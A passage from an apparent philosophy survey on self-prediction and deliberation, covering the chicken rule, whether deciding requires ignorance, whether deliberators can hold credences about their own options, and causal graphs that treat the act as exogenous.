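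Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. An agent that could rewrite its own code might also drop the rule. Yet nothing else is certain to work in his model. The only search order that guarantees the best result is to check the highest possible payoff first for every act, which has much the same effect as playing chicken. The rule is harder to apply to agents that use probabilities, because an agent that takes any act whose probability is zero may just give that act an infinitely small probability instead.

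The forum post *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* raises another objection, using an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it. From a brain scan, we might prove that the agent will picture only 5, without first proving anything about its choice. But if it took the $10, it would have to picture 10. Assuming that it takes the $10 therefore leads to a contradiction, from which we could prove anything about taking the $10. The post claims that the chicken rule would not prevent this.

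The objection seems mistaken. If the agent's system can prove that the agent will picture only 5, and that the agent would picture 10 before taking the $10, then it can prove that the agent will not take the $10. The rule would then make the agent take the $10, so an accurate scan showing only a 5 cannot be among the system's axioms. Someone else can still use such a scan to predict the agent, as Ben predicts Ann, as long as the agent's system does not include it.

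## Knowing a choice by making it and knowing it from evidence

Slepnev's agent follows a rule that stops it from ever proving what it will do. People have no such rule, so they can come to believe a prediction of a choice they are still making. Suppose Ann gives up her plan at half past nine and goes back to weighing the two jobs. At eleven Ben, who is now out of his dungeon, calls to tell her she will take L. He has never been wrong about her, his prediction takes the effect of his call into account, and she believes him. But she does not yet see why L is the better job. Can she still choose between them?

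### The claim that deciding requires ignorance

Many philosophers would say that she has nothing left to choose. The principle behind this is that nobody can deliberate over what she already knows will happen. Hunt (2008) remarks in *Omniprescient Agency* that it has seemed to many philosophers about as secure as any truth. Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart defended a version of the principle in 1958, Carl Ginet in 1962 and Richard Taylor in 1964.

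In *Self-Prediction*, Oldenquist gives the reasoning as a dilemma. If someone thinks she knows what she will try to do tomorrow, then either she has already decided to do it, or she believes that it is not up to her. In both cases she has nothing to decide. Ginet thought that people make up their minds in order to replace uncertainty about their own future acts, or attempts, with something like knowledge. Taylor similarly claimed that a person deliberating whether to do something does not know whether she will do it.

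This claim is independent of Oldenquist's regress. The regress arises only for predictions worked out from causes, but these can be about any event the prediction might influence, including a revolution or a fall in share prices. The claim about ignorance is limited to decisions and covers foreknowledge from any source, including a telephone call. If the claim is correct, Ann stopped deliberating when she believed Ben.

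### Ginet's argument that decisions have no causes

Ginet used the claim to argue that nothing causes our decisions:

1. If a decision can have causes, then a person can in principle know what she will decide before she decides it.
2. Nobody can know what she will decide before she decides it.
3. Therefore a decision cannot have causes.

Suppose that Ann cannot take L without deciding to. Any set of conditions sufficient for her taking L must then include her decision. If nothing causes that decision, nothing that happened before it was sufficient for her taking L, so determinism is false.

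The argument is valid, but the regress gives us reason to doubt its first premise, since Ann may be unable to predict a caused decision that someone else can predict. Oldenquist also cites A. J. Stenner's point that an event can be predictable in principle without being predictable in all possible circumstances, and Ann's circumstances are unusually bad for predicting her own decision.

A surprise party has the same structure. Ann's friends can cause her surprise and predict it to the minute, but she cannot know about the party beforehand, because then it would not surprise her. Ginet's reasoning would wrongly imply that nothing could cause her surprise.

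Ginet could repair the argument by claiming that nobody can know anyone's decision in advance. Fernandes (2016), in *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, notes that Ginet and Taylor did make a similar claim about other people's decisions. But the dilemma does not support that claim, because Ben can know what Ann will decide without having decided anything himself and without thinking that the choice is out of her control.

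Taylor's own argument against determinism has a related fault. *Taylor's Deliberation Argument (P 361a)* (Lee 1999) sets it out in three premises. The first is that we can deliberate about whether we will do something. The second is that we cannot deliberate about it if it is possible to know beforehand what we will do. The third is that if determinism is true, it is possible to know this beforehand. The second premise is much stronger than the claim about ignorance, which implies only that Ann cannot deliberate once she herself knows what she will do. Ann was deliberating at half past ten, even though Ben already knew what she would do.

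### What exactly was unknown?

Oldenquist raises a difficulty for the claim about ignorance by asking what a person can learn only by deciding. She cannot learn that she will take L, since she may change her mind or die before noon. He concludes that she learns only of her decision, not any fact about the future.

If so, the claim becomes much weaker. Before Ann decides, she cannot know that she *has* decided on L, because it isn't true yet. Similarly, nobody can know at nine o'clock that the eleven o'clock train has left, but many people know that it will leave. We would need a further reason to think that Ann cannot know what she will decide.

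People sometimes say they know what they are going to decide, and Oldenquist lists several ways to explain this away. Suppose Ann had said on Sunday that she knew she would choose L on Monday. She might have decided already and been thinking of Monday's announcement as the decision. She might have decided provisionally and assumed a last review would come out the same way. Or she might have had a strong hunch and called it knowledge. One of these explanations will fit most examples, but a philosopher who insists that one of them must always fit is already assuming the principle, so the explanations don't support it.

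Kapitan describes a case that these explanations fit less easily. At ten in the morning, Mr Hawkins decides to take his son bowling at three, and he asks his secretary to remind him at 2:45. At 2:44, busy and forgetful, he starts wondering whether to play golf or take his son bowling at three. He has not abandoned his decision, because he will accept the reminder as soon as it comes. So he is deliberating about something he has already decided to do and already believes he will do, in the sense in which people believe things they aren't thinking about.

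Kapitan therefore replaces actual ignorance with a presumption of ignorance. A deliberator must presume that she does not yet believe either that she will do the act or that she won't. Hawkins meets this condition at 2:44 and fails it a minute later. Ann fails it as soon as she believes Ben, because she is aware of what she now believes. On Kapitan's account, taking R no longer seems open to her, even though she would still take R if she chose to.

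Ann could have kept deliberating if Ben had told her only that he knew which job she would take, without naming it. In a similar case, Kapitan imagines Nadia, who has ruled out chocolate and is choosing among the other 32 flavours of ice cream. An astrologer has convinced her that the stars have already settled that she will not choose one particular flavour of the 32, but she has no idea which. If Taylor were right that deliberators must take their choices to be undetermined, Nadia could not deliberate about which flavour to choose. Kapitan thinks she obviously can, since she is hungry, she has likes and dislikes, and she will get whichever flavour she chooses.

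### Why beliefs must leave the decision open

Fernandes tries to derive the need for ignorance from what it takes to regard something as an option. Her model has six conditions, of which four are independent. Applied to Ann, they are:

1. Ann's beliefs do not rule out her deciding on L.
2. She is practically certain that if she decides on L, she will take L.
3. She regards at least one other act as an option in the same way.
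4. She believes that these options exclude one another.

To be practically certain of something is to treat it as settled in one's thinking and planning. Fernandes's example of a golfer facing a difficult putt supports the second condition, which may look too strong given how often plans go wrong. The golfer can decide to try for the putt, but we would not normally say that he decides to make it, because he can't yet plan on the ball going in. This suggests an answer to Oldenquist's question. When Ann decides on L, she gains something she can plan around, though the plan may fail. She can tell her friends where she will be working and stop reading about the other firm.

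Suppose Ann is practically certain, before deciding, that she will decide on L. By the second condition, she is then practically certain that she will take L, and by the fourth, she must rule out taking R. But deciding on R would mean taking R, so her beliefs also rule out deciding on R, which leaves L as her only option. This violates the third condition, so she is not deliberating.

The argument depends mostly on the first condition. Fernandes recognises that anyone who thinks Ann can be sure of her decision and still have to make it will reject that condition. Fernandes therefore needs other support for it, and some of that support comes from how odd the alternative sounds. Suppose Matt is sure that he will decide to phone his mother on Sunday. He can tell her to expect the call, keep the evening free and think about what to talk about. We would be puzzled if he then told us that he was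 still wondering whether to phone her.

Fernandes also appeals to the purpose of deliberation, which she thinks is partly to settle what we will do so that we and others can rely on it. Michael Stocker had already argued in 1968 that deciding may also fix a person's will, and that someone who already knows what she will do may still need that. Fernandes accepts that decisions can have both functions. This concedes quite a lot, because if Ann can still need to commit herself to L after learning that she will take it, then deciding has a use that does not depend on ignorance.

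The hardest test is a predictor whom the deliberator trusts. Fernandes imagines Mark, who has long watched Sandy make predictions that always come true. Sandy tells him that he will *decide* to stay at home instead of travelling. If Mark is rational and believes her, then on Fernandes's view he can no longer deliberate about it, so he does not decide to stay at home, and Sandy is wrong. Her prediction fails because believing it prevents Mark from making the decision, not because he is contrary like the two-light box.

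If Sandy had said only that Mark *will* stay at home, she could be right. Mark would then stay at home without having decided to, and he might regard this as something he does by instinct, or feel like a mere instrument of the world. Ben told Ann only that she would take L, not that she would decide to, so Fernandes can allow that he is right too. But it is much easier to imagine someone staying at home for a week without deciding to than signing an employment contract by instinct.

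In a later paper, *Freedom, self-prediction, and the possibility of time travel*, Fernandes applies the same principle to a time traveller who wants to kill his grandfather. If the traveller follows his evidence, he will be certain that he won't succeed, so he cannot reasonably deliberate about doing it.

### How people normally know what they will do

If somebody asks whether you believe it will rain tomorrow, you will probably answer by thinking about clouds and forecasts, not about your own psychology. The philosopher Roy Edgley called this feature of one's own thinking "transparency", and Richard Moran made it central to his 2001 book *Authority and Estrangement*. It does not extend to other people, so you need evidence about Ben to find out whether he believes it will rain.

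*Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price, 2019) draws on Moran's view that the same is true of action. If a friend asks Ann which job she is going to take, she will normally answer by working out which job *to* take, and she does that by looking at salaries and commutes. When she reaches a conclusion, she also learns a fact about herself, which she can tell others. Ben could have learned the same fact by studying her brain, but she learned it by making up her mind.

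Moran grants that people can also know what they will do from evidence alone, but he denies that anyone could know her whole mind this way. Ann's original plan was an attempt to do so for a morning. If she treated every thought as data about herself, and never asked whether the thought was true or the act worth doing, she would have no beliefs or judgments for the data to be about.

A deliberator can still take evidence into account. In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler describe a special and hard problem, which is to explain how an agent can consider evidence in deciding without turning the decision into an estimate of what she will do. They begin with someone who is thinking of running a marathon that assigns places by lottery. The odds of getting a place may affect whether it is worth training, but they can't settle whether to enter.

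### Two explanations of the gap

While she is deliberating, then, Ann seems to lack a piece of knowledge about herself that Ben has. Alan Hájek finds this suspicious, because a deliberator usually has better evidence about her own choice than onlookers do. Liu and Price offer two explanations of the gap. (Their main concern is whether a deliberator can give probabilities to her own options.)

**Updating takes time.** While someone is revising an opinion, they can have no definite level of confidence in it. Until lunch, Miss Marple was 75% confident that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and now she is pacing the garden, thinking it over. A constable who reported that she is 75% confident would mislead us, but he has no better figure to give, because she has not finished revising the old one. She is in this state because she has *more* evidence than the constable, who hasn't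 noticed anything new. Liu and Price think that deliberating is also a way of updating, about what one will do, so Ann's gap is no more mysterious than Marple's.

The size of such a gap depends on how the agent is built. Liu and Price describe two creatures that move left or right at random. One tosses a coin inside its head and can keep assessing evidence about the coin while it is in the air. The other has no coin, so it unplugs its own processor and tosses that. It can't predict the toss while the processor is in the air, because it can't think until the processor has landed. People may resemble the second creature if choosing takes up all their attention. In that case, a better brain or a helpful device could close the gap.

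The second explanation, that deliberation displaces self-observation, does not depend on speed or attention. Liu and Price illustrate it with a guest at a bed and breakfast. Each morning the owner asks him whether he will have toast that day and whether he expects to order toast the next day. The first question calls for a decision, and she can charge him if he says yes and leaves the toast. The second calls only for a forecast. Every day he predicts that he will order toast the next morning, and then he doesn't. After a week the owner loses patience and changes the second question to whether he expects to order toast *today*.

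Something is wrong with her second question, and there are three possible practical explanations. The guest may be unable to think about both questions at once. The answer to the second may be trivial once he has answered the first. Or his expectation may be changing so fast while he decides that reporting it is pointless. A cleverer guest, or one whose phone predicted his orders, might avoid some of these difficulties.

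Liu and Price think transparency gives a deeper reason. If the guest asks himself whether he expects to order toast today, he answers by considering whether to order it. The owner has therefore asked him the same question twice, and paying more attention would not help him find a difference. Liu and Price accept that a phone in his pocket might correctly predict his order while he is still making up his mind. But they do not count the phone as part of the agent, since it is not responsible for what he orders. Similarly, someone who guesses a tennis umpire's ruling in advance is not helping to umpire the match.

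On this view, Ben's prediction is like the phone's forecast. It may be perfectly accurate, but when Ann asks herself what she is going to do, she is asking which job to take, and to answer that she has to consider the salaries and commutes again.

This seems right about the question Ann asks herself, but it may not settle what she can believe. Liu and Price hold that she cannot base a belief about her choice on evidence while she deliberates. Yet the toast example shows only that the guest cannot reach such a belief by a separate inquiry into his own mind. Ann formed hers without any inquiry, because Ben rang and told her, and she would need some reason to stop believing him when she turned back to the jobs.

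### Being certain and still having to decide

Hieronymi rejects the idea that predicting and deciding belong to separate "standpoints", so that nobody can reasonably regard something as certain while deciding about it, at least without switching standpoints. She traces this idea to Kant, who wanted to make room for freedom in a world that science describes. She thinks we need only her distinction between two questions, whether one *will* act and whether *to* act, and the different reasons that bear on each. A person can have answers to both at once and use one in reaching the other. For example, a player who expects to lose a match anyway may decide to throw it to save her strength.

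Hieronymi concentrates on what she calls happy cases, in which people predict that they will do what they also think they should. A witness may be certain that she will tell the truth in court, and her confidence may be part of her reason for agreeing to testify. To explain why such certainty is harmless, Hieronymi separates it from the belief that the outcome does not depend on one's decisions. The two can come apart in both directions:

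| | It depends on her decision | It does not depend on her decision |
|---|---|---|
| She is certain | A witness who knows she will tell the truth | Anyone's eventual death |
| She is uncertain | Ann's choice at nine o'clock | A genetic condition that may or may not cause an illness |

Deciding is usually pointless for everything in the right-hand column, however uncertain it is. But it would be absurd for the witness to treat her testimony like her death, as something that will happen whatever she decides. Oldenquist held that either belief is enough to prevent deliberation. In his view, someone who believes she will do something cannot deliberate about it, even if she believes she will do it freely. So he and Hieronymi disagree about the top-left cell of the table.

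One argument on Oldenquist's side is that a person who is deciding must regard the future as open, and she cannot regard it as both open and certain. Hieronymi replies that the argument relies on two senses of "open". A decider has to believe that the future depends on her decision, but she can believe this and still be certain of the future, provided she is also certain of her decision. She also does not have to seriously imagine that she might decide the other way. Similarly, when we settle whether two times two is four, we reject the answer "no" without first picturing a world in which it is correct.

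A second argument is that the witness is certain only because she has already decided. Hieronymi answers with cases in which the certainty comes from someone else, such as that of a person whose best friend is sure she will adopt a child.

Another of Hieronymi's examples is more fanciful but harder to explain away. A woman who keeps skipping her morning walk pays neuroscientists to make sure that she decides to go every day at 7:30. One cold morning, before 7:30, she loses her resolve and decides to stay on the couch, still confident that the scientists will somehow change her mind. At 7:30 she thinks, "eh, fine", and decides to go. Hieronymi sees no point at which the woman must lose confidence in the scientists to make this decision. Nor can we say that she had really decided to go beforehand, because a few minutes earlier she had decided to stay.

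If Hieronymi is right, Ann can believe Ben and go on weighing the jobs. As she comes to see what is good about L, her trust in him will probably grow. When she decides, she will know in two ways that she is taking L, from his testimony and from having made up her mind.

Fernandes could reply that if Ann is still weighing the jobs, she is not practically certain that she will take L. Ann's plans are one test of this. Suppose that after Ben's call she cancels a viewing of a flat near R. She is now treating L as settled, and Hieronymi allows that people may do a little planning based on a prediction like this. But Ann still has to decide to accept L. Fernandes can decline to call this deliberation, since it no longer serves to tell Ann what she will do, but Fernandes would then need another name for how Ann gets from believing Ben to signing the letter. Hieronymi's description seems better here,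 because people normally accept jobs for reasons, and Ben has not given Ann any.

Ann's position is worse if she is leaning towards R when Ben calls. She then has strong reasons to expect one future and strong reasons to bring about another. Hieronymi compares this with having good evidence for two inconsistent beliefs. A person can suspend judgment about those beliefs for as long as she likes, but Ann has to answer by noon.

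## Whether a deliberator can give probabilities to its own options

Suppose Ben is less sure when he calls at eleven, and tells Ann only that there is a 60% chance she will take L. That leaves both jobs open, so even Fernandes could allow that she can go on deliberating. But some decision theorists think Ann cannot adopt this figure as her own while she is still choosing. They hold that a deliberator should have no credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) about which option she will take, whether 60%, 50% or anything else.

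Isaac Levi summed up the view in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of it:

- **Weak thesis:** an agent who is making a choice does not give a credence of 0 or 1 to any of her options.
- **Strong thesis:** she gives her options no credences at all.

The weak thesis is close to the claim that deciding requires ignorance, which Fernandes defends and Hieronymi rejects. Under the weak thesis, Ann can be 60% or even 99% confident that she will take L. The strong thesis rules out every option-credence, meaning a deliberator's credence that she will take one of the options she is choosing among. But it allows conditional credences, so Ann can be 90% confident that she would take L if the firm offered her a flat.

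Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, accepts the strong thesis but rewords the weak one. He points out that Ann can be certain she will take one of the two jobs, as long as she isn't certain which. A credence of 0 in something also need not mean certainty that it won't happen. If someone picks a point on a line at random, each point has a probability of 0, but one of them will be picked. So Levi says a deliberator must regard each of her options as a serious possibility. With only two jobs to choose from, the difference between the two wordings hardly matters.

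### Betting on one's own choice

Wolfgang Spohn defended the strong thesis in 1977, in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*. He held that a model of a decision should contain no probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing among. One of his arguments relies on the usual practice of measuring credences by bets. If Ben will pay up to $7 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains tomorrow, his betting rate for rain is 7/10, and his credence in rain is 0.7. The rate should not depend on the size of the prize, so he should pay up to $14 for one that pays $20.

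Now suppose Ann can bet on her own choice. Job L is worth 100 units to her and job R is worth 97. A bookmaker offers her a ticket that pays 10 units if she takes L. If she buys it for C and takes L, she ends up with 110 − C. Without the ticket, the best she can do is 100, so she gains by buying it at any price below 10. If the ticket pays on R instead, buying it and taking R gives her 107 − C, which is more than 100 at any price below 7.

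Her betting rates are therefore 1 for L and 0.7 for R. Since she can take only one of the jobs, her credences in them cannot add up to more than 1, but these rates add up to 1.7. Her rate for R also changes with the prize:

| Prize | Most she will pay for a ticket on L | Rate for L | Most she will pay for a ticket on R | Rate for R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 7 | 0.7 |
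| 20 | 20 | 1 | 17 | 0.85 |

Ann would also sell a 10-unit ticket on R for any price above 0, because she could then take L and pay nothing. If 0.7 were a true betting rate, she would refuse to sell it for less than 7.

Spohn's explanation is that Ann can make either ticket win. She doesn't have to ask how likely she is to take R, only whether her net gain, the prize minus the price, is more than the 3 units she loses by taking the worse job. If a ticket on R pays 10 and costs 6, she gains 4 and should buy it. A ticket that pays 5 and costs 3 offers the same odds, but she would gain only 2, so she should refuse it. As Liu and Price (2019) put it in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, a bet like this merely adds a reward to one of the acts, so her response reveals nothing about her credence.

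### Whether credences are betting rates

Rabinowicz points out that Spohn's argument tacitly assumes that Ann is certain to take R if she buys the ticket on R. But she could buy the ticket and still take L, and if she fears that she will, she may refuse to pay 6 for it. She could rule this out if she were certain that she always acts rationally. But then she would also be certain of taking L when no bets are on offer and L is the better job, which the weak thesis forbids. Since the strong thesis implies the weak one, its defenders cannot assume that Ann is certain of her own rationality.

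Rabinowicz therefore constructs a version in which Ann only needs to think she would probably follow through. Before anyone offers her a bet, she thinks she probably won't take R. When the bookmaker offers a good bet on R, she expects to buy the ticket and then take R, so her credence in R rises. The offer changes the credence it was supposed to measure.

This version seems to prove too much. If the bookmaker offered Ann a bet today on a choice she will face next year, that offer would also change what she expects to do. Few people would conclude that she can have no credences about her future acts, although Spohn once seemed willing to. Rabinowicz considers a way to avoid this conclusion. If Ann knew that she would forget the bet as soon as she made it, the bet could not influence her choice next year, and the price she was willing to pay would show her credence. But if she has to bet and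 choose a job at the same moment, she cannot forget the bet before she chooses.

Rabinowicz accepts that a deliberator has no proper betting rates for her options, but he concludes that credences are not always betting rates, rather than that she has no credences. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, argues for the same conclusion with the example of a bet on falling asleep. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. But if he stood to win a million dollars for falling asleep, he would still be awake at five in the morning. The bet would lower his confidence, but that doesn't show that he had none before.

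James Joyce gave Levi a similar answer in a 2002 article, which Liu and Price quote at length. Joyce accepts that ordinary wagers cannot reveal an agent's credences about its own options, but he thinks this shows only that those credences are hard to measure, not that they are incoherent.

Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could in principle measure these probabilities. Ann agrees on a price for a 10-unit ticket on L and finds out only after choosing a job whether she has to buy the ticket or sell it. Until then she has no idea which it will be, so the agreement gives her no motive to prefer either job. If her credence in L is 0.6, the ticket is worth 6 to her. At a price of 5, she expects to gain 1 if she has to buy it and to lose 1 if she has to sell it. At a price of 6, she expects to break even either way. If she judges such agreements by the worse of the two expectations,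 she will accept only a price of 6, which reveals her credence.

The method depends on that rule for judging agreements, and under Levi's own rule she should refuse. Rabinowicz also admits that people rarely know so little about what a bookmaker will ask of them. Still, the example shows that an option-credence could affect which bets a person accepts.

### Levi's argument that rational choice would rule nothing out

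Levi also uses bets, but he asks what would follow if option-credences did match betting rates. When the bookmaker offers Ann a 10-unit ticket on L at a price C, she has four options:

| | Takes L | Takes R |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the ticket | 110 − C | 97 − C |
| Refuses the ticket | 100 | 97 |

At any price up to 10, she can do no better than buy the ticket and take L, so her betting rate for L is 1. If her credence equals her betting rate, she is certain that she will take L, and by the weak thesis, taking R is then no longer one of her options.

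The same thing would happen in every decision. The agent would foresee that she was going to choose rationally, and this would remove all the irrational options. Principles of rational choice are supposed to separate the options an agent may choose from those she may not, but they would never have anything to rule out. Levi says this is not a contradiction, but he thinks it would be fatal to any serious theory of rational choice, so he gives up option-credences instead.

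Rabinowicz objects that Levi confuses a combination of acts with one of its parts. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but if he is not sure that he will change lanes, he should not accelerate. Similarly, Ann may be willing to buy the ticket and take L, but unwilling to pay the full 10 for the ticket if she has any doubt about taking L. Levi replies that Ann cannot have such doubts in his example, because buying the ticket and taking L is a single option, and an agent must believe of any option that she will carry it out if she chooses it.

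Levi seems right about what Ann can choose, but then the price she would pay shows how much she likes the combination, not how confident she was of taking L before anyone offered her a bet. Levi himself says that a deliberator's betting rate for an option, if she has one, does not reveal how strongly she believes she will take it. He explains that his argument was always conditional on credences and betting rates being the same. So he and Rabinowicz disagree less about bets than about whether a credence is useful if it can't be used to price bets.

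Hájek also objects that Ann might be certain that she will choose rationally without being certain what she will choose, because it may take her all morning to work out that L is worth 100 and R is worth 97. Until then, she can regard R as a serious possibility. Levi could assume that an ideally rational agent sees such things at once, but then she would have nothing to deliberate about, and Hájek says the thesis would become "rationality crowds out deliberation".

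He also denies that foreseeing a choice removes the other options. When he is certain that he will order red wine, he is still able to order white. This does not quite refute Levi, who calls an option available only if choosing it is compatible with everything the agent fully believes. But it is unclear why principles of choice should apply only to options available in this sense. Even if Ann is sure that she won't take R, these principles can still imply that she is right not to take it.

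### Credences that no decision rule uses

Spohn had a simpler argument that does not involve bets. To choose between the jobs, Ann needs to consider what each would probably bring and how much she would like it, but not how likely she is to choose it. Spohn concluded that it makes no sense to attribute such probabilities to her.

Causal decision theory, which tells agents to choose the act that would cause the best results, illustrates his point. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives the expected utility of an act A as:

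U(A) = Σ P(K) u(A, K)

Each K is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does. P(K) is her credence in that hypothesis, and u(A, K) is the value of doing A if it is true. Suppose Ann thinks the firm offering L is equally likely to stay in the city, which would make the job worth 120, or to move away, which would make it worth 80. The expected utility of L is then 0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 80 = 100, whether she is 10% or 90% confident of taking the job, because P(L) does not appear in the formula. Joyce thinks this is right, since the likelihood of an act is no reason to perform it.

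Joyce nevertheless argues in his 2002 article that deliberators need option-credences, because we can't otherwise explain what causes their actions. For Ann to regard taking L as under her control, she must believe that she will take L if she decides to and won't if she decides not to. So if she is 60% confident that she will decide on L, she must also be 60% confident that she will take it. Joyce thinks that she makes up her mind by becoming certain of what she has decided, as she learns more about which job is better. Her belief is warranted, even though it goes beyond her earlier evidence, because having it helps to make it true. According to Liu and Price, Joyce uses "belief" for what others call an intention, so his disagreement with Levi is largely verbal.

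Rabinowicz asks why Ann should give up a credence merely because she doesn't need it to choose. At eight o'clock, she may have had good evidence for being 60% confident that she would take L. When she starts deliberating at nine, she learns nothing that undermines this evidence. The credence may even be useful, since there is little point in spending much time on an option that looks unattractive and is unlikely to be chosen. Spohn replied in private correspondence that this argument treats decision theory as a theory of how people deliberate, and he thinks it is entirely inadequate for that purpose.

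Hájek adds that credences have other uses, mainly to represent uncertainty. He quotes Edward Elliott, who points out that decision theory usually ignores how much an agent values events outside her control. Ann may hope for a sunny weekend, and nobody infers that she has no such preference just because her decisions can't affect the weather.

Some decision problems do seem to require option-credences. Suppose a rival who predicts Ann's choices with 80% accuracy has already arranged a salary cut at the firm he expects her to join. To calculate the expected utility of L, she needs a credence p that he expected her to take L. But her credence that she will take L is then:

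P(L) = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)

If p is 0.7, P(L) is 0.62. So when she gives a probability to something the rival has already done, she also gives one to her own choice. Hájek concludes that causal decision theory needs agents to have credences about their own options in such cases.

Levi concludes instead that such cases, including the best-known one, Newcomb's problem, are not proper decision problems. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that she would take that box alone. Decision theorists have argued for decades about whether she should take one box or both, but Levi thinks no deliberator could be in her situation.

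Levi and Hájek also draw opposite lessons from game theory. In 1987 Robert Aumann described conditions under which rational players would reach a correlated equilibrium, where each player's act is the best response to a signal she receives. He assumed that the players start with the same probabilities for every combination of their acts. If one player gives a probability of 0.4 to "I go up and you go left" and 0.2 to "I go up and you go right", she has given 0.6 to going up herself. Hájek sees this as a useful role for probabilities of one's own options, whereas Levi sees it as a reason to doubt Aumann's assumptions. Rabinowicz thinks most of game theory could do without such probabilities, but he is unsure whether Aumann's result could.

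### Gaps in a deliberator's credences

If the strong thesis is true, Ann has no credence in L while she deliberates, not even a low or vague one. Hájek argues that such gaps cause trouble throughout probability theory. On the standard view, people should change their credences only in response to new evidence. But Ann would have to give up her 60% credence at nine o'clock just because she had started deliberating.

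The gap would also spread to other beliefs. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 90% chance that her mother will be pleased if she takes L and a 30% chance if she doesn't. If she is 60% confident that her mother will be pleased, the laws of probability fix her credence in L:

P(L) = (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5

So Ann must have no credence about whether her mother will be pleased. Defenders of the strong thesis accept this consequence. Hájek thinks it makes gaps in credence much more common than they first appear.

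In one of his examples, which is very close to Ann's situation, someone is choosing between two university jobs when the dean at one of them suddenly offers her another $10,000 a year. It seems natural for her to think that she is now more likely to take that job, even though she is still deliberating. She could hardly think so if she had no credence before the offer that she would take it.

Hájek also describes people who do not know that a decision is their own. Suppose Ann reads an anonymous file about someone choosing between two jobs, and becomes 60% confident that this person will take the first one. She then discovers that the file is about her. It would be odd if her credence then disappeared. Or suppose she has two such files and knows that one of them is hers, but not which. If she is 60% confident that each person will take the first job, and her confidence does not depend on which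 file is hers, she is 60% confident that she will take it. To obey the strong thesis, she would have to give up her credence about a stranger's choice as well as her own.

Rabinowicz suggests that a defender might explain the disappearing credences by saying that one part of the mind forms credences and another makes choices. The 60% would remain in the first part but be hidden from the second. The philosopher Howard Sobel remarked that if someone interrupted a deliberator to ask what she would probably do, she would find that she already had an opinion. He thought nobody would say the opinion had just come into existence, except to save a theory. Rabinowicz's suggestion avoids the gap, but only by granting that Ann has the credence all along and doesn't use it in choosing.

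In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova accepts many of Hájek's criticisms but thinks he has missed why the thesis appeals to people. She borrows two cases from Berislav Marušić. In one, a person is thinking of running a marathon but has kept only 30% of her past resolutions to exercise, so she has a 30% chance of following through. In the other, she is disciplined, but places are assigned by a lottery that gives her a 30% chance. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases. But the runner can decide not to give up training, while she cannot decide to win the lottery. If she treats giving up as something that may happen to her, like losing the lottery, she makes a mistake that could cause her to fail.

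Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't eliminate it. The runner should not ignore her record, just as a smoker who wants to quit should not ignore how hard quitting is and try it without support at the most stressful time of the year. So the runner needs some credence about whether she will succeed, and Hájek's gaps need not arise. Vavova sketches two ways this credence could differ from the one in the lottery case. The runner might be more confident than the 30% chance warrants, although this breaks the rule that credences should match known chances. Or she might treat her record as weaker evidence than the lottery's odds.

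These suggestions do not answer Hájek's objections to the strong thesis. Vavova grants that the runner could bet on herself just as the bookmaker would, which suggests that the runner can have the ordinary 30% credence. The cases are also about carrying out a decision over several months. Levi counts an act as an option only if the agent is sure that she would perform it if she chose to, so he can let the runner doubt whether she will keep training. But he rules out a credence about whether she will decide today to start.

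### What the waiting argument needs

The betting arguments show that ordinary bets cannot measure a deliberator's option-credences. Spohn and Joyce agree that the likelihood of an option is no reason to choose it. But Ann can accept both points and still be 60% confident that she will take L, as long as she does not treat that confidence as a reason to take the job. So the case for the strong thesis fails. The weak thesis may be true, but these arguments do not support it. Levi uses it as a premise, and Hieronymi's examples count against it.

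The waiting argument does not depend on either thesis, because it concerns only whether Ann can complete a causal analysis of her own decision. If the strong thesis is false, she can estimate from her past choices that she is 60% likely to take L. If the weak thesis is also false, she can be certain that she will take L because Ben has told her so. Neither the estimate nor the certainty helps her complete the causal analysis.

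If the strong thesis were true, Ann would have a different reason to abandon her plan. Even if she could finish her calculation, she could not adopt the result as a credence while she was still choosing. The strong thesis would also prevent her from adopting a forecast from Ben during that time, whereas the waiting argument does not rule out learning from him what she will do.

Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* distinguishes the crowding-out thesis from the claim that if an agent is free to choose, nobody can always predict what she will do, even with full information about her and even if she does not choose at random. The waiting argument does not need this claim either, since it allows Ben to predict Ann perfectly from his dungeon.

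Ann might, less ambitiously, plan to take whichever job her record makes more likely. Like the rule about her caution, this would give her an answer without comparing the jobs. But if she is sure that she will follow the plan, she can't stay 60% confident of taking L and should instead be certain of it. If her record had made L only 40% likely, she should have been certain of taking R.

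## What an agent's model of its decision should say about its own act

To choose a job, Ann needs a way of reasoning that does not require a finished prediction of her choice. She could leave the causes of her choice out of her reasoning, as Wolfgang Spohn recommends. Or she could use a method that the philosopher Brian Skyrms worked out, starting from a rough estimate of what she will do and revising both that estimate and her view of the options as she thinks.

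### Deleting the arrows into the act

A causal graph has an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly influences. Ben, who observes Ann from outside, might draw this one:

```
character --> deliberation --> job accepted --> commute <-- firm's plans
    |
    +--> Ben's prediction
```

Ann's character influences how she deliberates, and her deliberation leads her to accept one job or the other. Her commute depends on the job and on whether the firm offering L moves out of the city. Ben bases his prediction on what he knows of her character.

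Spohn thinks Ann should deliberate with a different graph. To draw it, she deletes every arrow that points to her own act and keeps the rest:

```
character --> deliberation      job accepted --> commute <-- firm's plans
    |
    +--> Ben's prediction
```

Her act is now exogenous, meaning it has no causes within her model of the decision. Spohn calls actions the "causal blind spots" of the agent's view.

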